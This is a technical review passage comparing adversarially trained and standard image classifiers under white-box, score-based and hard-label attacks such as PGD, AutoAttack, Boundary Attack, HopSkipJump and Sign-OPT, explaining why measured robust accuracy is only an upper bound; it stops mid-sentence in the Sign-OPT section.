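# Adversarially trained and standard image classifiers under hard-label query attacks

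## What is being compared, and what an attack can prove

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks. Networks trained in the usual way classify ordinary photographs well but do very badly on photographs altered to fool them. A change too faint for a person to notice can switch the network's answer from "cat" to "frog". Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they call a procedure that searches for one an attack. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, trains the network on images that an attack has already altered. A standard network is trained only on ordinary images.

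Most of the strong attacks need access to the network's inner workings. A hard-label attack instead submits images, sees only the class the network assigns to each, and must find an adversarial example from those answers, usually within a fixed number of submissions (the query budget). Anyone attacking an image-recognition service over the internet is in roughly this position. The practical question is how much adversarial training helps against an attacker with so little information. If an attack runs out of queries without finding an adversarial example, that is weak evidence that none exists.

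### How small is a small change?

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. The values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so they lie between 0 and 1.

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An attack succeeds only if its change stays within a perturbation limit, written ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

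*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial images formally. If the network correctly assigns an image x to class c, then an image z is adversarial when the network's highest-scoring class for z is not c, the distance from x to z is at most ε, and z is a valid image with every value between 0 and 1.

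Results for the ℓ∞ norm don't carry over to the ℓ2 norm, or the reverse. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 limit could change a single colour value by about 127 steps, sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere in its neighbourhood:

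$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, y is its correct class and δ is the change made to the image. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against whatever the attack found.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

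$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives, for every colour value, the direction that raises the loss. Each step moves every value by α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to within that limit. For CIFAR-10 training, the attack started from a random point within ε = 8 of the original image (on the 0–255 scale) and took 7 steps of size 2. The network was then updated on the resulting image as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The paper notes that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the training loss still fell steadily.

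The evidence that seven crude steps of PGD come close to the maximum loss is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture is reasonable but unproven, and it covers only gradient methods.

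Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test images. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The gap has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture and found them 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

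### What the attacker can see

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the network's weights and gradients. A score-based attack has no access to those, but it receives the network's score for each class for every image it submits. If a change to the image lowers the score for "cat" from 0.91 to 0.88, the drop shows that the change helped. A hard-label attack receives only the predicted class, which would be "cat" both times. It gets useful information only at the decision boundary, the set of images at which the predicted class changes, so hard-label attacks spend most of their queries locating that boundary and moving along it.

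The threat model consists of the attacker's access, the norm, ε and the query budget. A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and use only the labels, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible hard-label attack. In practice, an implemented white-box attack can be weaker than a hard-label one, and evaluations with gradient attacks have overestimated the robustness of some defences when evaluations with label-only attacks did not.

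### Every measured accuracy is a ceiling

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a named attack, at a stated ε and a stated query budget (for white-box attacks, a number of steps). Without those particulars the figure means very little. The CIFAR-10 results in Mądry and colleagues are a good illustration, since they all belong to one training recipe and one ε, 8/255:

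| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD images made on a standard copy of the network, then submitted to this one | 86.0% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The borrowed images barely hurt it. Someone who had run only that test could have reported a network almost immune to attack.

Such differences persist even when both attacks are strong. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may alter only 50 pixels. With 10,000 steps each, an established attack reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy to 11.0% and a newer one reduced it to 7.4%.

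True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within ε causes an error. If an attack breaks an image, such a perturbation exists, and the image doesn't count towards true robust accuracy. If the attack fails, either no such perturbation exists or the attack missed it. Measured robust accuracy counts every image the attack fails to break, so it can't be lower than true robust accuracy. This holds for any attack, including white-box attacks. A weak attack misses more of the breakable images, and each miss raises measured robust accuracy.

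The same goes for distances. If an attack returns a misclassified image at distance d, the decision boundary is at most d away and may be much closer.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method scales to large networks in general. Certification instead gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation within ε changes the class. On one small CIFAR-10 network, this lower bound was 32.24%, close to the upper bound of 32.64% measured by attack.

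A measured figure can still come out too low, but only when something is wrong with the evaluation:

- The attack returns images beyond ε or outside the valid range of pixel values. Small slips are easy to make here, because some research groups work with ε = 0.031 and others with 8/255, which is 0.0314.
- The change alters what the picture really shows. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Even 8/255 is not entirely safe. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 adversarial images that its best CIFAR-10 network got wrong and judged 727 of them invalid, because the labelled object was no longer recognisable or the image had come to show something else. That is about 7 points of a 10,000-image test set.
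- The network has a random component, so that one unlucky draw looks like a successful attack. Croce and Hein averaged over five runs for such networks.
- The sample is small. In a tutorial, RobustBench runs plain PGD on 50 images and gets 58.0%, lower than the 59.53% that a much stronger attack gives for the same network on the full test set. With 50 images the standard error is about 7 points. The bound holds for those 50 images and says nothing firm about the other 9,950.

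### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Weak attacks can make networks look more robust than they are, so comparing defences requires a strong attack that everyone runs in the same way. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls. One maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The second loss helps when a network is very confident, because its cross-entropy gradient can be so small that it rounds to zero, leaving ordinary PGD with no direction to step in. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified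 image instead of any within ε. The last is Square Attack, a score-based random search with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one network, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Many of the original papers had also used white-box attacks, but had applied them badly or chosen ones that didn't suit the defence.

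Their results for Square Attack alone give a first idea of how much limited access weakens an attack. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.04% under the full AutoAttack. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the accuracies are 46.8% and 27.6%. So an attack with 5,000 queries and access to every class score still overstates robustness by at least 9 points on the CIFAR-10 network and 19 on the ImageNet network. A hard-label attack with 1,000 queries gets fewer responses, each with less information, so it would probably miss more adversarial examples.

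RobustBench is a public leaderboard and library of networks that uses AutoAttack as its common test. Croce and colleagues admit only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, because standard attacks tend to fail on other kinds even when those networks are not robust. AutoAttack remains the reference in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the benchmark's standard tool, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws most of its ImageNet networks from the leaderboard's AutoAttack ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a shortened version of AutoAttack, run on a quarter of the test images, gave accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's.

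AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a network with an added component called MeanSparse has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, but a follow-up attack designed around that component reduced it to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy known for each, so first place goes to the network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. A standard network is at the bottom of the same list, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

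On ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026 was 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network uses MeanSparse, and adapted attacks have lowered MeanSparse figures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the 62.12% may be too high. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a higher figure, which is not in Bunzel's list, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a one-billion-parameter network on more than a billion images and measured 71.0% under AutoAttack, with 83.9% clean. According to Bunzel, the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress there seems to have slowed, or at least submissions have.

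### Accuracy, difference and ratio

The ceiling argument applies to one network at a time. A comparison between a standard network and an adversarially trained one subtracts one measured accuracy from the other, or divides one measured boundary distance by the other. The ratio is called the robustness gain when the adversarially trained network's distance is the numerator. Neither the difference nor the ratio is necessarily an upper bound on its true value. The measured difference equals the true difference plus the overstatement for the adversarially trained network minus the overstatement for the standard one, so it can be too high or too low.

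Some invented numbers make this concrete. Attacks A and B are both valid, and both overstate the robustness of both networks:

| | Standard | Adversarially trained | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Measured with attack A | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Measured with attack B | 5% | 75% | 70 points |
| True boundary distance | 0.2 | 1.0 | ratio 5 |
| Found by attack A | 0.8 | 1.6 | ratio 2 |
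| Found by attack B | 0.25 | 2.0 | ratio 8 |

Attack A makes adversarial training look much less useful than it is, and attack B makes it look more useful.

In real measurements, a stronger attack can even reverse the ranking of two networks. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested have accuracies of 71.43% and 66.63% against Square Attack alone. Under the full AutoAttack, their accuracies fall to 0.26% and 59.53%.

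Many papers on hard-label attacks report a success rate, the share of attacked images for which the attack finds a misclassified version within ε and the budget. If the attack ran only on images that the network had classified correctly to begin with, the conversion is

$$\text{perturbed accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

where perturbed accuracy is another name for measured robust accuracy. For the network from Mądry and colleagues, 87.14% clean and 44.04% under AutoAttack correspond to a success rate of 49.5%. If a paper also counts images that were wrong before the attack began as successes, the formula no longer applies, and accuracy is simply one minus the success rate.

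The clean accuracy in that formula matters most when the attack is weak. The standard network has 94.78% clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues has 87.14%. If an attack succeeds equally often against both, the standard network remains more accurate. For example, an attack that succeeds on 20% of each network's correctly classified images leaves the standard network at 75.8% and the adversarially trained one at 69.7%. Even if the attack never succeeded against the adversarially trained network, it would have to succeed on 8.1% of the standard network's correctly classified images to make the two accuracies equal.

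## Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on an adversarially trained digit classifier

Until late 2017 there was no effective hard-label attack on deep networks that classify natural photographs. An attacker could train a substitute network, make adversarial examples for it, and hope that they also fooled the target. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which needs no substitute. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, however little that image resembles the original, and moves towards the original, whereas PGD and similar attacks start at the original and move away from it until the network errs.

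### Boundary Attack

Suppose the original is a photograph of a cat. The attack draws an image of pure noise, with every colour value chosen at random between 0 and 255, and submits it. If the network answers "cat", the attack draws again. Any other answer gives it a starting point, and from there it repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random direction, with one Gaussian number per colour value, and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
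2. Take that step, then adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This makes the step a sideways one. Submit the image. If the network answers "cat", throw the step away and draw a new direction.
3. If the network is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and submit again. Keep the new image if the network is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the old one.

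The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Up close, the decision boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps from a point on it should land on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the sideways step is too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens it. If half or more do, the attack lengthens it. The inward step shrinks when too many inward moves fail and grows when most succeed. The attack has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

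This method is simple but uses many queries. If the inward step stayed at 1%, cutting the distance tenfold would take about 230 successful steps. Each takes two queries, and failed sideways steps add more. Brendel and colleagues found that the inward step usually has to shrink as the image approaches the original. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow and strong gradient method, needed 16,000 evaluations of the network and as many gradients. DeepFool, a fast gradient method that treats the network as linear at each step, needed 7 evaluations and 37 gradients.

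With that many queries, Boundary Attack does as well as the gradient attacks. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the median ℓ2 distance works out to 0.13 for Boundary Attack, 0.13 for DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini–Wagner, with colour values between 0 and 1. So on standard networks, an attacker who sees only labels needs more queries but can eventually find adversarial examples almost as close to the original images.

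### HopSkipJump

In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) set out to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. They note that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, attacking a single image takes eleven hours with 1.2 million queries and about half a minute with 1,000.

When a sideways step in Boundary Attack fails, the classifier returns the original label, which shows that this direction leads back across the boundary, but the attack discards that information. HopSkipJump uses both the queries that return the original label and those that don't to estimate the boundary's orientation.

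Let S(x) be the highest score the network gives any wrong class minus its score for the correct class. S is positive where the network is wrong, negative where it is right, and zero on the decision boundary. A hard-label attacker sees only the sign of S, +1 or −1, which Chen and colleagues write as φ(x). The gradient of S at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the misclassified region. Each iteration of the attack estimates that direction and moves along it.

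The attack runs a binary search along the line segment between the original image and a misclassified one. It submits the midpoint to the classifier, keeps the half where the class changes, and repeats until the remaining interval is tiny. The search ends at a point $x_t$ just on the misclassified side of the boundary.

**Direction estimate.** The attack draws $B_t$ random unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{B_t}$, submits the image $x_t + r_t u_b$ for each, and computes

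$$\widehat{\nabla S}(x_t) = \frac{1}{B_t - 1}\sum_{b=1}^{B_t}\big(\phi(x_t + r_t u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\,u_b$$

where $r_t$ is a small probe length and $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $B_t$ answers. Probes that landed on the misclassified side pull the estimate towards themselves and the others push it away. Subtracting $\bar\phi$ matters because binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If $x_t$ lies a little inside the misclassified region, most probes return +1 whatever their direction, and without the correction those uninformative answers would add noise.

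**Step.** The attack moves from $x_t$ along the estimated direction. It first tries a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, then halves the step until the network misclassifies the result. Then the next binary search begins.

The step usually moves the image further from the original, but the next binary search follows a new line back and crosses the boundary at a different place. If the direction estimate was reasonably accurate, that crossing is closer to the original than the last one.

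For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack changes every colour value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate. The binary search then lowers the limit on how far any value may differ from the original.

With exact gradients, Chen and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 procedure converges to a stationary point, where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. That could be a local minimum, with a closer point elsewhere on the boundary. They also prove that the average direction of the estimate approaches the true one as $r_t$ goes to zero. This says nothing about how far off a single estimate is when it comes from a hundred probes in thousands of dimensions. For a perfectly flat boundary, a short calculation gives the typical cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions:

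$$\cos\angle \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi d / 2B}}$$

where d is the number of values in the image. With 100 probes on a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) the cosine is 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. The estimate is barely better than a random direction, whose expected cosine is zero, but a slight lean the right way in every iteration is enough for steady progress.

### Where the queries go

The direction estimate uses nearly all the queries in an iteration. Iteration $t$ uses $B_t = 100\sqrt{t}$ probes, so the first five use 100, 141, 173, 200 and 223. With the paper's settings, a binary search on a CIFAR-10 image takes 18 queries for the ℓ2 norm and 24 for ℓ∞. The step-size search takes one query if the first step works and one more for each halving.

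A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five iterations, 5,000 queries about 16, and 20,000 about 43. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump has made only about five rough estimates of the boundary's orientation.

The formula for the cosine suggests that an attacker with few queries can do better by searching fewer dimensions. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2020) restrict the search to a structured low-dimensional subspace and choose each query by Bayesian optimisation, a method designed to need few trials. They report success rates 2 to 10 times higher than earlier black-box attacks, with 10 to 20 times fewer queries. HopSkipJump's results at 1,000 queries are therefore not an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve with that many.

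### Standard CIFAR-10 networks

Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, using a standard 20-layer ResNet. These are the median distances between each original and the closest adversarial example found:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.127 | 0.023 |
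| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The ℓ∞ comparison is a little unfair to Boundary Attack, which was designed only for the ℓ2 norm. But its ℓ2 distances are also much larger than HopSkipJump's, and they hardly change between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. A second standard network, a 121-layer DenseNet, gave much the same distances, so the architecture seems to matter little.

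The table also shows how much attacks with a small query budget overstate the distance to the decision boundary. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.13 with 20,000 queries, and the true median may be lower. With 1,000 queries, its median was more than four times 0.13, and Boundary Attack's was 21 times 0.13.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the perturbation limit. At the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5, HopSkipJump would fail on more than half of the images after 1,000 queries, because its median perturbation (0.56) is just above the limit. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude that an undefended network was fairly robust. At 5,000 queries, the median is well below the limit.

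After 1,000 queries, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (0.031). Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to reach the same share. All or nearly all of the apparent robustness on the remaining 30% is overstated. Mądry and colleagues trained a similar small ResNet on ordinary images, and 20 steps of PGD at the same limit reduced its accuracy from 92.7% to 0.8%.

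Chen and colleagues make their own comparison of HopSkipJump with white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. Carlini–Wagner reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33, and the basic iterative method (BIM), a gradient attack that is essentially PGD, reached an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.014. HopSkipJump needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to reach similar distances. On larger ImageNet photographs, it had not converged after 25,000 queries.

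### The adversarially trained MNIST network

Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They attacked a small public network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. Mądry and colleagues had trained it on images altered by 40 steps of PGD within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. A change of 0.3 moves a pixel by about 76 levels on the 0–255 scale, which turns a black background visibly grey but leaves the digit readable to a person.

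With 50,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.3 of the original for 11.0% of images. BIM, with full access to the gradients, succeeded on 7.4%. Chen and colleagues convert the 11.0% to an accuracy of 87.58%, which implies a clean accuracy of 98.4%. The same conversion gives an accuracy of 91.1% under BIM.

Fifty thousand queries allow roughly 80 iterations, which is not a low budget. For 1,000 queries, the paper plots a curve but gives no success rate at 0.3. It describes HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries as comparable to BIM and Carlini–Wagner on this network. Across the three defences, it describes the results at 1,000 to 2,000 queries as acceptable but worse than the best white-box attacks. Boundary Attack generated no adversarial examples with 1,000 queries. This presumably means none within the distances plotted, since the attack starts from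 a misclassified image.

Extra queries should only bring adversarial examples closer, so the success rate at 1,000 queries is very unlikely to exceed the 11.0% reached at 50,000. If "comparable to BIM" holds at exactly 0.3, the 1,000-query rate is around 7%, and the measured accuracy is around 91%.

That would be a surprisingly small overstatement for five rough direction estimates, but even the strongest known attacks reduce this network's accuracy only from about 98.5% to about 88%. An attack that returned every image unchanged would therefore overstate robustness by only 10 or 11 points relative to those attacks. A weak attack can distort an evaluation of the standard network much more. Mądry and colleagues trained the same architecture on ordinary digits, and a single gradient step reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Returning every image unchanged would overstate that network's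 robustness by at least 92.8 points.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a standard MNIST network with the same layer sizes, which allows a rough comparison at equal budgets. HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance was 0.235 at 1,000 queries, so it broke more than half of the images within 0.3. Under this attack, the standard network would have less than 50% accuracy and the adversarially trained one about 88% or more, a difference of at least 38 points. Under white-box attacks, the difference is above 80 points. Boundary Attack's median distance on the standard network was 0.788 at 1,000 queries and 0.700 at 5,000. At either budget, the standard network would keep more than half of its accuracy, and adversarial training would appear to improve robustness less than it does.

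### A defence that fails at 1,000 queries

The distilled network in the same experiment behaved very differently. Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first's class probabilities. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a constant called the temperature, which softens the probabilities. The second network skips this division at test time, which makes it so confident that the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. Gradient attacks in early tests had success rates as low as 0.5%, which people mistook for robustness.

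Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack on distilled and standard versions of an MNIST network. The median ℓ2 distance was only about 8% larger on the distilled version, so distillation had barely moved the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the distance was about 50% larger. A simple gradient attack failed completely on both distilled networks.

At the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images for the distilled MNIST network with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. For the adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 11.0% with 50,000 queries. So 1,000 queries were enough to distinguish distillation, which had only hidden the network's gradients, from adversarial training, which had moved the decision boundary, though they are too few to measure the adversarially trained network's robustness accurately.

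### Beating BIM

HopSkipJump beat BIM, a white-box attack, on the adversarially trained network, 11.0% to 7.4%. BIM is a weak way to use gradients on this network, so the result does not show that access to gradients is useless here.

BIM runs gradient ascent on the loss once, starting from the original image. Restarting PGD from many random points lowers accuracy noticeably on MNIST. In the original paper, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 91.8% with one starting point and 89.3% with 20.

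Later evidence comes from a public contest that Mądry's group ran to break a second copy of the network, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The group released the weights in October 2017 and then opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists the network's accuracy as 92.52% under a single run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% under 50 runs. Other researchers then reduced it to 88.79% in August 2018, 88.06% in early 2019, and 88.00% in August 2021. The last of these entries, called Guided Local Attack, was still in first place when the contest closed to submissions in May 2022.

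One of the strongest entries on the white-box leaderboard uses no gradients. *Square Attack* (2019), the paper behind the score-based random search in AutoAttack, reports 88.25% on this network. The attack used up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image, or a million queries on the hardest images, with access to every class score.

The table collects these results. The success rates for the contest network use the 98.53% clean accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for it.

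| Attack at ℓ∞ 0.3 | Attacker's access | Accuracy left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | white-box | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | white-box | 92.5% | 6.1% |
| BIM | white-box | 91.1% | 7.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 runs | white-box | 89.6% | 9.0% |
| AutoAttack | mostly white-box | 88.5% | 10.2% |
| Square Attack, 50 runs | class scores | 88.3% | 10.4% |
| Guided Local Attack | white-box | 88.0% | 10.7% |
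| HopSkipJump, 50,000 queries | labels only | 87.6% | 11.0% |

On these numbers, HopSkipJump matches the best white-box attack and is 0.3 percentage points ahead. I would not put any weight on that lead. The BIM and HopSkipJump rows may come from the other copy of the network. Also, if Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images, as in their other MNIST experiments, the standard error of the 11.0% is about one percentage point, which is larger than the lead.

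Several quite different methods all reduce the classifier's accuracy to about 88%, so its true robust accuracy is probably not far below that, though no attack can prove it.

### How far does MNIST generalise?

Label-only attacks match gradient-based attacks only on MNIST, because its handwritten digits are almost black and white. Chen and colleagues found that more than 91% of MNIST pixels are either above 0.9 or below 0.1. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, no change smaller than 0.4 affects the rounded value of those pixels, and the attacks are limited to changes of 0.3.

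The adversarially trained network learned something close to this trick. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes ReLU(αx − β), which is zero until the pixel value x passes a threshold and then rises linearly. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so an attacker can't tell from it that a permitted change could push a pixel just below the threshold past it. That probably explains why random restarts help PGD so much here. It may also explain why HopSkipJump does well, since it starts from heavy noise, with many pixels already past the threshold, and moves back toward the original image.

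The trick does not fully explain the network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) got better results with plain rounding in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They trained an otherwise ordinary network on rounded digits, and its median ℓ∞ distance under their strongest combination of attacks was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network. At the limit of 0.3, however, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network.

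Hidden gradients distort the ℓ2 results for the adversarially trained network much more. Schott and colleagues attacked it and a standard network with a range of methods, counting images that were wrong from the start as having distance zero:

| ℓ2 attack | Median distance, standard | Median distance, adversarially trained | Robustness gain | Accuracy at 1.5, standard | Accuracy at 1.5, adversarially trained |
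|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 13% | 88% |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 18% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 21% | 37% |
| Best of all attacks on each image | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 8% | 35% |

When measured with gradient attacks, adversarial training appeared to move the decision boundary four to seven times further from the inputs. Boundary Attack showed that the boundary had hardly moved in ℓ2 distance, which makes sense for a network trained only against ℓ∞ changes. All of the attacks did about equally well on the standard network, so the overestimate comes almost entirely from the adversarially trained one. *Square Attack* confirms the weakness at an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, where PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy and Square Attack left 2.4%.

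A Boundary Attack with few queries would probably not have shown this. On Chen and colleagues' standard MNIST network, its median ℓ2 distance was 5.45 after 5,000 queries and fell to 1.50 only at 20,000. HopSkipJump's median distance was 2.46 after 1,000 queries.

The order of the attacks reverses on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein ran the parts of AutoAttack separately on the adversarially trained networks from Mądry's group. On the MNIST network, Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy and the better of the two PGD variants left 90.57%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the better PGD variant left 44.28%, about nine points below Square Attack's figure. Square Attack was the strongest part, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in their study, while a gradient attack was usually strongest on CIFAR-10. Colour photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so rounding them is a weak defence, and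 the gradients of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network guide an attacker well.

A hard-label attack that runs out of queries can also overstate the CIFAR-10 network's robustness by about four times as much as the MNIST network's, because AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 43 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on MNIST. HopSkipJump's near-perfect result on MNIST is no evidence that it would come close to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The RayS experiments test this directly.

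## Sign-OPT and measuring distance instead of accuracy

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump move a misclassified image closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced OPT, which instead searches from the original image for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. For each image, OPT outputs a distance rather than a success or failure at a fixed ε, and most papers on its successors also compare attacks by average distance.

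### From labels to a distance

Gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly, and a label stays the same under almost every small change to the image. OPT builds such a quantity out of labels. Let f(x) be the class the network predicts for x, and y the correct class. For a direction θ, define

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq y\Big\}$$

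The function g(θ) is the distance from the image x, along direction θ, at which the network first errs. Turning θ slightly usually changes g only slightly, so an attacker can reduce g step by step. The smallest value of g over all directions is the boundary distance. The network doesn't need to have gradients, and Cheng and colleagues also used OPT on classifiers made of decision trees, which have none.

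To measure g for a new direction, OPT moves outward in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval. When a good estimate of g is available, it starts there and moves 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points. The steps may jump over a thin misclassified region on the ray, so the measured distance is an upper bound on g.

The attack then nudges θ by a small random vector u, measures g again, and takes the difference as the slope in the direction u. It repeats this for 20 random vectors, multiplies each slope by its u, and averages the results to estimate the gradient. Every slope needs its own binary search, which makes OPT slow. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, OPT's average ℓ2 distance was 0.205 after about 41,000 queries and 0.145 after about 134,000. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack reached 0.101.

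### One query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that the attack can do without the size of each slope. To learn only whether θ + σu is better than θ, for a small number σ, go the *old* distance g(θ) in the *new* direction and submit that one image:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\sigma u)-g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f\Big(x+g(\theta)\,\dfrac{\theta+\sigma u}{\|\theta+\sigma u\|}\Big)=y\\[2mm] -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

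If the network still gives the correct class, the boundary is further away in the new direction. If the network is wrong, the boundary is closer. Sign-OPT does this for Q = 200 random directions and updates

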